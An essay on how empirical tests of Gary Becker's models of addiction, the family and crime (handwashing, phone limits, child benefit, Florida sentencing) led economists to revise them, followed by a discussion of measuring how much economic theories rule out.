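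Some households received a soap dispenser with a hidden sensor that recorded the time of every press. In some villages, these households could also earn a ticket for each day they used the dispenser before dinner, and exchange the tickets for household goods. *Making healthy practices habitual*, a summary by the American Economic Association (2022), reports that families offered tickets washed 62% of the time, against 36% for those given only the dispenser.

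Families who had received tickets went on washing more for several months after the tickets stopped, as we would expect from a habit. The difference then disappeared, but the next winter they washed nearly twice as much as the others. A stock of habit that simply decays can't recover by itself. Perhaps some of the habit remained and the season of coughs and colds gave people a reason to act on it, but that explanation adds an assumption to the model.

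To test for foresight, the researchers held a lottery for monitoring among families who had only a dispenser. A surveyor visited the winners every two weeks and showed them a record of their washing. Some winners learned about the monitoring roughly six weeks before it began, two weeks after receiving the dispenser, and others only on the day it began. If families ignored the future, advance notice would give them no reason to wash more before monitoring started. Monitoring raised washing by 23%. Before it began, the families who expected it washed 39% more than those who did not, and the difference grew as the date approached.

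Reminders could also explain the extra washing, because surveyors circled the date on the family's calendar, put a sticker on the dispenser and repeated the date at every visit. In a parallel part of the experiment, some families with tickets learned in advance that they would soon earn three tickets a day instead of one. They had the same circled date and sticker, but washed no more than families who didn't know. This counts against the idea that reminders alone caused the increase, although these families were already washing often and had less room to improve.

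Hussam and colleagues thought the result for tickets also fitted the theory, because tripling the tickets raised washing by only 8% when it happened, so there was little to prepare for. That is a fair reading of the model, in which people build up a habit only if they expect to use it. But they had also listed, among the possible reasons for finding no advance response, that the future change might be too small to matter, so finding no response would not by itself have refuted foresight. The result for monitoring is more persuasive, because a myopic habit would not have produced it.

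### Limits on a phone

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ran the same kind of experiment on phone use, with roughly 2,000 American adults in 2020. According to The Hamilton Project, a policy research group, the experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers paid some people to use these less for a limited time. Their use stayed lower after the payments ended, so part of their original use was habit.

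Becker and Murphy would have predicted habit formation, but they would also have expected people to take it into account. Allcott and colleagues found evidence that people pay little attention to it. The families in West Bengal may have done better because they already thought of handwashing as a habit they lacked.

Allcott and colleagues also let people set limits on their own future screen time, and those given this option used their phones substantially less. This bears on the central assumption of the 1988 model, that people plan consistently, because a consistent planner gains nothing from such a limit. The participants were partly unaware of their self-control problems, which places them between Gruber and Köszegi's naive and sophisticated smokers.

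The economists combined these results in a model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. They observed the effect of the limits directly, but the 31% figure depends on the model being roughly right. Participants also differed widely around the average. A chart by The Hamilton Project (2026) sorts 1,933 participants by how much of their daily use the model attributes to self-control problems, in bands from less than 10 minutes to 150 or more.

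Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) returned to the experiment in a policy brief and argued that habit makes self-control problems worse over time, since an extra hour of use today leads to more use later. In March 2026, a court held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. If people chose their phone use the way addicts choose their consumption in Becker and Murphy's model, it would be harder to argue that a habit-forming design harms users who know about it.

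### Whether addicts carry out a plan

The Norwegian economist Ole Rogeberg objected to the way economists used such evidence. In a letter that the statistician Andrew Gelman (2009) published on his blog, Rogeberg complained that, in the theory, people take more and more heroin because they have worked out that this is the best way to manage their "addiction stocks". He quoted Becker and Murphy's statement that present and future behavior "are part of a consistent, maximizing plan". He had argued in *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously* (2004) that economists accept such theories as possibly true even though the theories rest on wildly inaccurate assumptions and no evidence could falsify them.

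A model that predicted a city's cigarette sales to within 1% every year would help a treasury estimate how much a tax will raise. But we still wouldn't know whether the smokers were following plans, breaking them every morning, or responding to a campaign that happened to come before each tax. Rogeberg and another economist, Hans Olav Melberg, argued that evidence good enough for statistical prediction isn't good enough to support claims about what causes people's behavior or whether it makes them better off. The social theorist Jon Elster, who has written extensively on addiction, has long insisted that to explain an action by a person's reasons, we must show that those reasons caused it.

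Friedman's defense of unrealistic assumptions holds when the treasury only needs to predict how smokers will respond to a tax, but it fails when economists use the model to decide whether the tax helps smokers. The two hypothetical smokers that Gruber and Köszegi compare respond to prices in almost the same way, but only one of them benefits from the tax.

Rogeberg went too far in calling the theory unfalsifiable, at least if he meant all of it. The tests in West Bengal and among phone users could have contradicted the claim that past consumption raises present consumption, but both supported it. The claim that people prepare for a change they know about held for monitored handwashing, remains uncertain for cigarettes and did poorly for phones. Becker and Murphy predicted this advance response before anyone had looked for it properly, and the prediction has been right at least once, which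 makes it progressive in Lakatos's terms. The claim that people carry out consistent plans has fared worst, because people value limits on their own behaviour that would be useless to them if they carried out such plans.

His criticism is fairer when applied to later work. In *Addiction Classics* (2020), he observed that economists had extended the theory to match an increasing number of consumption patterns. Each extension makes it harder to find a pattern that would count against the theory as a whole. Much of the 1988 model also went untested. Kaestner and Callison knew of no earlier study that had assessed it other than by testing whether past and future consumption affect present consumption. Such tests can't show whether two similar smokers' consumption diverges because they started on different sides of an unstable point, or whether people who take up heroin are better off than if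 someone had stopped them.

Researchers can test whether smokers follow a plan by comparing what they expect to do with what they later do. Gruber and Köszegi cite a survey that followed American high school seniors who smoked. Of these, 56% said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31% had quit by then. Becker and Murphy could say that the others had learned something new or met with unexpected stress, but that would not easily explain the result for those who smoked more than a pack a day. In that group, 72% of the students who had expected to be smoking five years later were doing so, compared with 74% of those who had expected to stop.

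## Tests of the family and crime models, from the 1990s

Becker's models of the family and of crime also made predictions that could fail, and several did once economists had suitable data. Economists who studied the family then gave up the assumption that a family has a single utility function. Those who studied crime mostly kept Becker's assumption that offenders weigh costs and benefits, but revised their assumptions about what offenders know, what they want or how far ahead they look. Some of these revisions ruled out results that nobody had yet tested for, while others only accommodated the findings that had contradicted Becker's models.

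### Child benefit and the price of a blouse

Suppose a husband brings home £150 a week and his wife £50, and he gives her £30. If the government takes £10 a week from him and pays it to her, and he behaves like the altruistic head of the family in Becker's model, he cuts his gift to £20 and everyone buys what they bought before. The transfer would also leave spending unchanged in any other family that acts as if it maximizes one utility function within one budget. Economists call this income pooling. It implies that a government can't help children by paying their mothers instead of their fathers.

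This is hard to test because families choose much of their income themselves. A wife who takes a job may need new clothes for it, so higher spending on women's clothing when wives earn more doesn't show who controls the money. A British reform in the late 1970s let economists avoid this problem, because the government moved a substantial child allowance from husbands to wives without giving couples a choice.

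In 1997, Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales studied the reform using data from a national survey of household spending. They looked at clothing because we can usually tell whether a man, a woman or a child will wear it. If families pooled their income, the reform should not have changed how they divided clothing spending among the three. They found strong evidence that spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to men's.

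*Out of the Wallet and into the Purse*, which covers a wide range of goods, reports shifts in spending on men's tobacco as well as on clothing, and concludes that children gained at men's expense. Couples without children, whom the reform did not affect, showed no similar shift. Both findings count against the explanation that fashions changed at the same time. The name the government gave the money might have led parents to spend it on children, but wouldn't explain the change in spending on women's clothing.

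Becker's model implies pooling only while the head is giving money to the rest of the family, so a defender could reply that many British husbands gave their wives nothing. We could check this reply by looking at families in which the wife had no earnings. She must have been living on her husband's money, so as long as he was giving her more than the value of the allowance, the family's spending should not have changed.

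### Two utility functions and one weight

Economists already had alternatives in the bargaining models that Marilyn Manser and Murray Brown published in 1980 and Marjorie McElroy and Mary Jean Horney published in 1981. In these models, each spouse has a separate utility function, and what each gets depends partly on how well each would do if they failed to agree. Suppose the couple with £150 and £50 save £40 a week by living together and split the saving equally. He then has £170 to spend and she has £70. If £10 of income moves from him to her, he has £160 and she has £80.

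Pierre-André Chiappori's collective model, from 1988, leaves out the details of the bargain. It assumes only that the couple don't waste opportunities, so neither could be better off without making the other worse off. In the usual case, they act as if they maximize

mU_w + (1 − m)U_h,

where U_w is the wife's utility, U_h is the husband's, and m is the weight on hers. If m never changes, this is a single family utility function again. If m rises when the wife receives more of the income, spending shifts towards what she wants.

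A theorist who can move m about might seem able to explain anything, but the same m has to apply to every good. Suppose two things affect m without affecting tastes or the family's total budget: the wife's share of income, z₁, and how well divorce law treats wives, z₂. If x_i is spending on good i, then

(∂x_i/∂z₁) ÷ (∂x_i/∂z₂) = (∂m/∂z₁) ÷ (∂m/∂z₂).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the good, so the ratio on the left must be the same for shoes, tobacco and everything else. For example, moving £10 to the wife might raise spending on children's shoes by £2 and cut spending on tobacco by £1. If a new divorce law then raises spending on shoes by £4, it must also cut spending on tobacco by £2, and the model is wrong if the cut is only 50p.

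The collective model allows everything that the single utility function allowed and more, so it is a retreat, but a limited one.

*Gender inequality in expenditure Great Britain 1978 to 2019* (2025) points out that economists still usually measure the effects of policies as if households shared their resources equally, because they can't observe who gets what. If parents instead spend child benefit on their children, this method underestimates how much the children gain.

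### Thirteen cents on the dollar

Parents and their grown children usually have separate homes and incomes, which makes it easier to see what one gives the other. Let s be the share of their combined income that an altruistic father wants his son to have (40% in the earlier example), Y_p the father's income and Y_k the son's. The gift is then

T = s(Y_p + Y_k) − Y_k = sY_p − (1 − s)Y_k.

If a dollar of income moves from the son to the father, the gift rises by s + (1 − s), or one dollar. A more altruistic father gives more, but every father who gives at all should raise his gift by the full dollar. An economist therefore can't explain a different result by changing the assumption about how much parents care.

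Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff (1997), in *Parental Altruism and Inter Vivos Transfers*, tested this with a long-running American survey that records the incomes of parents and their grown children. They found that when a dollar of income moved from a child to parents who were already giving the child money, the parents gave less than 13 cents more. Defenders of the model could not easily attribute this result to uncertainty, limits on borrowing or differences in altruism between families, because the test allowed for all three.

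A response this small also removes the rotten kid's reason to behave. In the earlier example, the selfish son gave up $5,000 to earn his father $8,000. If his father's gift rises by at most 13 cents for each dollar the father gains, the son gets back no more than $1,040 and loses at least $3,960.

*Testing Parental Altruism* proposes repairing the model by recognizing that parents may treat a child's income this year as a sign of what the child will earn later. The one-dollar prediction then no longer follows. Suppose a father plans over two years and wants his son to have 40% of the family's total income, split equally between the years. The son earns $1 less this year and the father $1 more. If the father concludes that the son will also earn $1 less next year, he expects the family's two-year total to fall by $1, so the amount he wants his son to have this year falls by 20 cents. He therefore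 raises his gift by 80 cents and saves the other 20 cents of his extra dollar for later.

In this simple case the repair accounts for 20 of the missing 87 cents. Over many years it could account for up to 40 cents, if the father expects each later loss to be no bigger than this year's. The repair also implies that parents should still make up the whole dollar when they learn nothing about the future from a change in income, as with a bonus that everyone knows won't be repeated.

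A simpler way to fit the result is to go back to treating gifts as a good like wine, an approach Becker had rejected. Parents with an extra dollar might then spend 13 cents of it on gifts, whether or not their child had become poorer. This would explain the 13 cents but give up the prediction that made Becker's model worth testing.

### An eighteenth birthday in Florida

Becker's 1968 model of crime implies that longer sentences deter crime. Comparing places with long and short sentences is a poor test of this, because governments may lengthen sentences when crime is high. Even if longer sentences deter nobody, they reduce crime by keeping offenders locked up, which economists call incapacitation.

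Lee and McCrary (2009), in *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, avoided both problems by using exact dates of birth and of offenses. In Florida, someone who commits a crime the day before turning 18 normally goes to a juvenile court, and someone who commits it a day later goes to an adult court. Lee and McCrary followed 64,073 people arrested there for a felony before the age of 17. For each week from the seventeenth birthday, they calculated what share of those not yet arrested again were arrested for a serious crime, such as burglary or robbery. Wages, friends and policing don't usually change suddenly on a birthday, so a sudden drop in that share at 18 would show fear of the adult courts.

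Among people arrested, the chance of an adult conviction followed by prison or jail rose from about 3% to 17%, and expected time in custody by about 230%. But the odds of arrest fell by only about 1.8%, and Lee and McCrary could rule out a fall of 11% or more.

To work out how large a fall to expect, they turned Becker's model into one in which a new criminal opportunity arrives every day. The offender takes it if its value exceeds a threshold b*. If we ignore the crimes he would miss while in custody, the threshold for a stay of S days is

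b* = c × p/(1 − p) × (1 + δ + δ² + … + δ^(S−1)),

where c is the cost of a day in custody, p is the chance of being caught and δ is the weight he gives to each day compared with the day before. Lee and McCrary put p at 8% and the average stay at 63 days for a juvenile and 207 for an adult. For someone with a yearly discount factor of 0.95, those stays are as bad as about 63 and 204 days served immediately, so the threshold more than triples at 18. The full model predicted that the odds of arrest would fall by about 94%.

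The prediction matches even an 11% fall only if δ is about 0.71, so that each day counts 29% less than the one before. An offender this impatient would weigh both stays as about three and a half days and have little reason to care which court he faces. When Lee and McCrary allowed more flexibility in how valuable criminal opportunities are, they needed less extreme impatience, but their best estimates still implied a yearly discount factor of no more than 0.022, which makes a dollar next year worth about 2 cents now. Chaloupka's least educated smokers valued it at 7 cents. Lee and McCrary could not, however, statistically exclude more patient offenders.

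Becker had explained weak responses to the severity of punishment by supposing that offenders enjoy risk. That explanation isn't enough here, because in the earlier example of a risk seeker, a harsher penalty still had more than half the effect of an equal percentage rise in the chance of punishment.

### Impatient, ignorant or already in a gang

Extreme impatience has a testable consequence, because people who ignore the later years of a sentence should still care about being caught. Setting δ to 0.71 fits the model to offending around the eighteenth birthday, but with the original distribution of opportunities it also implies that a 10% rise in the chance of being caught would cut crime by about 44%, far more than studies of policing suggest.

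The economist could then change the distribution of opportunities. Lee and McCrary admit that if this distribution is unrestricted, any fall in crime at 18 is compatible with longer sentences having no effect or an unlimited one. The result depends on how many opportunities lie near the threshold, which nobody observes. They therefore assume that more valuable opportunities are never more common than less valuable ones, since people protect valuable things better. Under this assumption, a 10% increase in sentences can reduce crime among these young offenders by at most 1.3%, however patient the offenders are.

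*Crime, Punishment, and Myopia* (Lee and McCrary 2005), an earlier draft, considered other repairs. One was to assume that crime rewards these offenders so well that no plausible sentence would deter them. But then a higher chance of arrest shouldn't deter them either, and most studies find that police reduce crime. This repair therefore makes a testable prediction, which seems to be false.

Perhaps teenagers don't know that adult courts are harsher. Everyone in the Florida sample had been arrested before, though, and may have been warned. This explanation would be a convenient excuse if nobody could check what teenagers know, but if it is right, telling them about the adult courts should reduce crime at 18.

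Lee and McCrary preferred a third repair, in which offenders, like Gruber and Köszegi's smoker, put an extra discount on everything after the present. Offenders would then respond little to an increase in sentence from two to six weeks, but a good deal to one from two to six years. California's three-strikes law provides a rough check. It raised the expected sentence for people with two earlier serious convictions from about five years to more than twenty, and by one estimate cut their offending by about 20%. That is a small response to such a large increase, so it gives this repair little support.

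Arora (2018), in *Juvenile Crime and Anticipated Punishment*, made a bolder change to Becker's model by assuming that young people build up criminal capital. This makes later crimes more rewarding, much as listening to music increases the enjoyment of later listening. A boy who expects adult penalties at 17 therefore has less reason to join a gang at 14. If a state raises the age for adult courts from 17 to 18, crime should rise among younger teenagers, even though their own penalties haven't changed. Becker's original model doesn't predict this rise.

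Arora tested the prediction with changes in four northeastern states. Arrests of 13- to 16-year-olds rose for crimes linked to street gangs, including robbery, burglary and drug offenses, but not for drunk driving or breaking liquor laws. The published version, Arora (2023), reports a considerably larger response among younger teenagers than the estimated response at the threshold.

Arrests of 17-year-olds did not rise significantly, although the model implies they should have. The 2018 version suggests that police record fewer crimes by people they must treat as juveniles. There is some evidence for this explanation, although it looks ad hoc. Recorded crime jumps at 17 in states where adulthood begins at 17, and at 18 where it begins at 18. But under-recording can't easily explain the small response in Florida, where Lee and McCrary studied serious crimes by people who already had records.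 *Homicides and the Age of Criminal Responsibility* avoids arrest records by using violent deaths in Brazil as a sign of involvement in crime, and finds no discernible deterrence at the threshold.

Criminal capital is the most progressive of these repairs in Lakatos's sense, because it led Arora to look for a response where nobody would otherwise have expected one. It also conflicts with the repair based on impatience. If a boy stays out of a gang at 14 because of a court he would face at 17, he cannot be so impatient that he barely cares about next week.

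### More police or longer sentences

Estimates of the effect of longer sentences vary widely. Lovett (2018), in *Do Greater Sanctions Deter Youth Crime?*, used the same birthday in California and found that violent crime fell by 10% to 12%. The table compares this with the Florida result and with earlier estimates that Lee and McCrary discuss.

| Evidence | Fall in crime when punishment rises by 10% |
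|---|---:|
| Florida, at age 18 | About 0.1%, at most 1.3% |
| California, violent crime at age 18 | 1.5% to 1.7% |
| California's three-strikes law | 0.6% to 1.0% |
| American states, juvenile violent crime | 4.0% |
| Italy, prisoners released early | 7.4% |

The two largest estimates are also the hardest to interpret. The one for American states uses yearly data on how many young people were in custody, so it may include incapacitation. The other comes from Italy, which released prisoners early in 2006 on the condition that those who committed another serious crime would also serve the time they had left. People with more time left reoffended less. But as the funder Coefficient Giving points out, people with less time left had spent longer in overcrowded prisons, which may have made them more likely to reoffend.

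The evidence on police is stronger. Vital City's *Weighing the impacts of policing* describes a study of central London after a terrorist attack, in which a 10% increase in police activity reduced crime by 3% to 4%. Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues (2022), in *Police Force Size and Civilian Race*, estimate that each additional American officer prevents about 0.1 homicides. They also find that larger forces make fewer arrests for serious crimes, which matters for Becker's theory because we would expect more arrests if police reduced crime mainly by locking up more offenders.

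Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, a review of twenty years of research, found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to good legal jobs, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment. Doleac (2024), in *Why Crime Matters, and What to Do about It*, also concludes that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity, and cites evidence from DNA databases. When police add known offenders' DNA to a database, they are more likely to catch those who reoffend, and reoffending falls sharply. *How Legal Punishment Affects Crime* (2025), a more recent review, is more cautious. It lists five ways in which punishment can reduce crime and eight in which it can increase it, and finds the evidence on many of them mixed or inconclusive.

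Becker's framework remains useful for stating the policy choice. Durlauf and Nagin ask how a government should combine the chance of punishment p and the sentence L while keeping pL constant. Becker's risk-neutral offender would be indifferent between these combinations. On present evidence, a government that hired fewer police and lengthened sentences to compensate would probably get more crime.

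### Teaching people to weigh costs

Defenders of Becker's approach can call all this ordinary science. Economists derived precise predictions, tested them against data that could have contradicted them, and changed their models when the predictions failed. Pollak helped refute income pooling, and five years later he still described Becker's influence on family economics as pervasive. The two positions are consistent, because a model can be worth having even if economists mainly use it to decide what to test.

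Critics in Blaug's tradition can answer that economists never exposed maximization itself to refutation. When the family turned out not to act as a single maximizer, economists gave each spouse a utility function. They explained teenagers' failure to respond to a threefold increase in punishment by assuming that the teenagers were impatient or had criminal capital.

The critics are right that the bare claim that people maximize something cannot be refuted, but this matters less than they suppose. Advice about which parent should receive child benefit depended on income pooling, which economists tested and rejected, and not on the bare claim. The complaint is stronger for crime, because Lee and McCrary inferred offenders' impatience from the same small response that impatience was meant to explain. A separate measure of impatience, such as how the same people handle money, would make that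 explanation much more convincing.

Doleac describes evidence that is harder to reconcile with the core. In a randomized trial in Chicago, cognitive behavioral therapy reduced violent arrests among boys in schools and juvenile detention. The therapy trains people to think more deliberately about the consequences of their actions. If the boys had already been weighing these as Becker supposed, the training should have made little difference. An economist could reply that careful thought takes effort and that the therapy made it easier. But if so, people should think harder when more is at stake, and in Florida the stakes tripled on a date every teenager knew in advance.

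## Identity, fairness and social standing as parts of utility, from 1996

In 1977 Stigler and Becker urged economists to explain behavior without appealing to differences in taste. Becker later conceded, as Dabbs recounts, that tastes were too important to ignore. In *Accounting for Tastes* (1996) he kept the idea of a stable utility function, but put so much more into it that two people with the same function could want very different things. Other economists added to the utility function a dislike of inequality, or a wish to behave as members of one's group are supposed to. These additions made it easier to fit behavior that had been hard to explain, and economists needed a way to measure how much a model still ruled out.

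### One function and different tastes

In a simple version of Becker's extended utility function, a person's utility in year t is

u(x_t, y_t, P_t, S_t),

where x and y are goods. P is personal capital, meaning past consumption and other experiences that affect utility now or later. S is social capital, the influence of what friends and others in the person's circle have done. Both stocks build up and wear away, like the consumption capital of the earlier models. People have less control over S, because it depends largely on other people's choices.

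Suppose a football match is worth 5 + 2P + 3S dollars to anyone, where P is the number of matches the person saw last year and S is the number of friends who go. Anna saw ten matches and has four friends who go, so a match is worth $37 to her. Ben saw none and has one friend who goes, so it is worth $8 to him. If a ticket costs $15, Anna buys one and Ben doesn't. If three more of Ben's friends start going, a match is worth $17 to him and he buys a ticket too.

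Becker would say that Ben's extended utility function is the same as before and the same as Anna's, although most people would say that Ben has acquired a taste for football. The rule connecting goods, experience and company to utility stays fixed, while a person's ranking of a match against $15 can change every season. In a passage that Altman (2018) quotes in *Extending the theoretical lenses of behavioral economics*, Becker calls personal and social capital "constraints that operate through preferences". He largely gives up the 1977 claim that explanations based on prices could replace explanations based on tastes.

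Altman thinks the change was an improvement. He argues that economists had left upbringing and friends out of their models and then called people irrational when the models failed. He also points out that P and S can matter even if people don't look ahead, so an economist can accept this part of Becker's theory without assuming farsighted planning. But an economist who can choose the sign of the weight on S, and who infers S from attendance instead of counting friends, can fit any rise or fall in attendance. With a weight of −3, for example, Ben would be a snob who lost interest as his friends arrived.

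The theory is much less flexible if S has to match what friends actually do. Suppose that when tickets go up by $2, each person attends one match fewer, plus half a match fewer for each match their friends cut on average. If the price rises for only one person in a large circle of friends, that person attends about one match fewer. If it rises for everyone, each person attends 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or two, fewer matches. The club could test this by giving discounts to scattered individuals in one town and to whole groups of friends in another, then comparing how many more matches each person with a discount attends.

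### Monday's plan and Friday's drink

Rogeberg (2003) raised a different problem in *Preferences, Rationality and Welfare in Becker's Extended Utility Approach*. He distinguished objective time from anticipated time, which is the future as a person imagines it when choosing. He argued that, with this distinction, even time-inconsistent choices and choices made under the influence of a drug can count as rational.

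Suppose a man plans on Monday to save his pay on Friday. On Friday he has two drinks and spends it all. On each day he picks what looks best among the futures he anticipates at the time, so he maximizes utility both times. If his employer had paid the money straight into a savings account, he would have been better off by Monday's ranking but not by Friday's. Calling both choices rational gives us no reason to prefer either ranking.

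Rogeberg thought Elster's charge that Becker's approach is incoherent rested on a misreading. But he concluded that the approach is difficult to use for welfare economics, and that it might instead make us doubt whether theoretical discussions of rationality can establish how well off real people are. This undermines Becker and Murphy's argument that people who become addicted because they are unhappy would be even unhappier without the drug, but it does not affect the predictions about prices.

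### Turning down two dollars

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, say $10, and a second player accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but many people refuse low ones.

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt explained this in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999) by adding a dislike of inequality to utility. With two players, a person who gets x while the other gets y has utility

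U = x − α max(y − x, 0) − β max(x − y, 0).

Here α measures how much she minds having less than the other player, and β how much she minds having more. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than α.

A responder who accepts s dollars, where s is less than 5, leaves the proposer with 10 − s. Her utility is s − α(10 − 2s), and refusing gives her 0, so she accepts if

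s ≥ 10α/(1 + 2α).

If α is 1, the lowest offer she will accept is $3.33. An offer of $4 gives her a utility of 4 − 2 = 2, but $3 gives her 3 − 4 = −1.

The formula becomes more useful when the same person plays a second game. Suppose a woman accepts $3 but refuses $2, which puts her α between 1/3 and 3/4. An experimenter then offers her either $4 each for herself and a stranger, or $5 for herself and $9 for the stranger. Equal shares give her a utility of 4, and the second option gives her 5 − 4α, which is at most 3.67, so she should choose equal shares, and the model is wrong about her if she takes the $5.

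Fehr and Schmidt used results from ultimatum games to choose how α and β vary across the population, then applied the model to other games. In one, several proposers compete to have a single responder accept their offer. The model predicts that the responder will get nearly everything, even if the proposers hate inequality, because a proposer who loses gets nothing and falls behind anyway, so he may as well outbid the others. Earlier experiments had found this. A theorist who assumed only that people like equal shares would have predicted a more even split.

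Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann ran a harder test in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences* (2011). They measured each participant's α and β and used them to predict the same person's choices in other games. The model's predictions were fairly accurate for the group as a whole but much less accurate for individuals.

Inequality aversion also failed a test that Fehr himself helped to run. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003), Armin Falk, Fehr and Urs Fischbacher reported how often responders refused a split of 8 for the proposer and 2 for themselves. When the proposer could have offered an equal split instead, 44% refused. The figure was 27% when the only alternative was 2 for the proposer and 8 for the responder, 18% when there was no alternative, and 9% when the alternative was for the proposer to keep all 10. The amounts at stake in accepting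 or refusing were the same each time, and α has to stay the same across all four versions, so inequality aversion predicts the same refusal rate in each. The results contradict that prediction, and responders evidently cared about the proposer's intentions too.

### Who does the housework

In *Economics and Identity* (2000), George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton let utility depend on a person's own actions, other people's actions and her identity. She gains or loses utility from her identity according to how well her own and others' behavior fits the prescriptions for her social category, such as "man" or "woman".

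Akerlof and Kranton applied this to housework. If couples divided chores only by who had more time, a wife who did all the paid work would do as little at home as a husband in the same position. They reported American data in which husbands who did all the couple's paid work did about 10% of the housework. As the husbands' share of paid work fell, their share of the housework rose, but on average to no more than 37%. Akerlof and Kranton suggested that many couples regard housework as women's work, so a husband who does it loses some of his identity as a man.

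This is plausible, but an economist who chooses the size of the loss to match the 37% can't also use the 37% as evidence for it. The pleasure of voting raises the same problem. Akerlof and Kranton drew on sociologists' descriptions of how people think about men's and women's work for their prescriptions. An economist could go further and ask couples about this first, then predict which husbands will do more housework when their wives take a job.

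Marianne Bertrand, Emir Kamenica and Jessica Pan tested a related prescription, that a husband should earn more than his wife, in *Gender Identity and Relative Income within Households* (2015). They found that the number of American couples drops sharply at the point where the wife starts to earn more, which looked like good evidence that couples avoid this situation. But Natalia Zinovyeva and Maryna Tverdostup later traced a similar drop in Finland to couples who work together and whose earnings become equal, which need not reflect identity.

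Inequality aversion and identity are both additions to the utility function, but inequality aversion restricts the theorist more. Once an economist has estimated α in one game, she must use the same value in the next. In an identity model, a prescription about housework implies nothing about voting or smoking, so she needs another prescription for each, though she can still test each one separately.

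### Success rate minus area

Reinhard Selten used the share of possible behavior that would pass a test to give theories credit for what they rule out. His measure is

m = r − a,

where r is the share of actual observations that fit the theory and a, the area, is the share of possible ones that would. A theory that permits everything always succeeds, so it scores 1 − 1 = 0.

A responder who must decide in advance whether to accept each whole-dollar offer from $1 to $10 has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible patterns of answers. Inequality aversion permits only five of them, because the lowest offer she accepts must be between $1 and $5 and she must accept everything above it. If 95% of responders fit one of these five patterns, the theory scores 0.95 − 5/1,024, or about 0.945.

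Most of the other patterns are absurd, though, such as accepting $3 and refusing $7. If we count as possible only the patterns in which anyone who accepts an offer also accepts every better one, 11 remain, including refusing everything. The area is then 5/11 and the score falls to about 0.5. If we also assume that nobody refuses half the money or more, only the five permitted patterns remain and the score can't be above zero. The theory and the responders are the same in all three calculations. On the strictest view of what is possible, inequality aversion rules out nothing in this game, and its only content is the link it makes between this game and others.

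Selten's measure also does not account for the kind of behavior a theory permits. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) compares two models. In one, an outcome is always higher in situation A than in situation B. The other permits an arbitrary patchwork of squares covering half of all possible pairs of outcomes. Both models have an area of one half, although only the first describes a clear regularity.

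Theories stated as formulas cause more trouble. Einsiedler (2026) explains in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* that their exact predictions usually have no area, so every such theory looks as restrictive as possible. But a line has no area even if it winds through a square so tightly that it comes close to every point. An economist satisfied with a close fit could use such a line to fit almost anything.

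### Fitting invented answers

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, which a journal published in 2026, measured how closely a model can fit invented data. Their main example was prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk. In the version they tested for gains, a person values a prize z at z^α and treats a probability p as if it were

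w(p) = ηp^γ ÷ [ηp^γ + (1 − p)^γ].

If γ is 0.5 and η is 1, a 5% chance counts as about 19% and a 95% chance as about 81%. (This α is unrelated to the one for inequality.)

The real data came from experiments in which people stated the sure amount they valued as much as a lottery. For example, 179 people in Zurich valued a 95% chance of winning 20 Swiss francs at 15.16 francs on average, though its expected payoff is 19 francs.

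Fudenberg and colleagues use two measures. Completeness is the share of the possible improvement over a naive rule that a model achieves:

(naive error − model's error) ÷ (naive error − lowest achievable error).

The naive rule, that people value a lottery at its average payoff, had an error of 98.32. Prospect theory's error was 63.75, and the lowest achievable was 61.87. Prospect theory therefore achieved 34.57 of the possible 36.45 reduction in error, which made it 95% complete.

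To measure restrictiveness, they generated 100 sets of random answers and fitted the model to each as closely as possible. They divided the model's error on each set by the naive rule's error and averaged the ratios. A score of 0 means the model can fit anything, and a score of 1 means it never does better than the naive rule. Prospect theory scored 0.29, so it was on average 71% complete even on random answers. The table compares it with simpler versions, which set the missing parameters to 1.

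| Parameters free to vary | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---:|---:|
| α, γ and η | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| α and γ | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| γ and η | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| α only (expected utility) | 0.18 | 0.81 |

For these data, the version with γ and η beats the one with α and γ on both measures. Adding α to γ and η improves the fit slightly but makes the model much more flexible, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much we value a better fit. The number of parameters is a poor guide to flexibility, since the two versions with two parameters differ in how much they rule out.

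The scores depend on which invented answers count as possible. Fudenberg and colleagues required each answer to lie between the lottery's two prizes, and never to fall when the prizes or the chance of the larger one rose. When they dropped the second requirement, prospect theory's restrictiveness rose only from 0.29 to 0.35. When they kept both requirements but made high, low or middling answers slightly more common, restrictiveness ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. For a set of lotteries with three prizes, it was 0.50. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes the invented data as coming from a "predefined eligible set", which an economist has to define from what she already believes about people.

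*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) points out that completeness also depends on choices, such as the data set and which features of each situation the economist lets the models use. The choice of naive rule matters too. Einsiedler used a cruder one, a guess halfway between the two prizes, and found expected utility 62% complete for gains instead of 18%, mainly because that rule is easier to beat.

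### Parameters from earlier experiments

Both measures let the economist choose the best parameters after seeing the data. Einsiedler asked what happens if the parameters must come from earlier research instead. For prospect theory and expected utility, these values came mainly from a review of 812 estimates in 166 papers. Einsiedler drew parameters at random from the range such studies suggest and tested them on the Zurich lotteries without further fitting. The table gives the completeness of prospect theory, expected utility and disappointment aversion, in which people give extra weight to disappointing results.

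| Theory | Gains, fitted | Gains, earlier estimates | Losses, fitted | Losses, earlier estimates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prospect theory | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.98 | −0.29 |
| Expected utility | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.59 | −0.51 |
| Disappointment aversion | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.87 | −2.04 |

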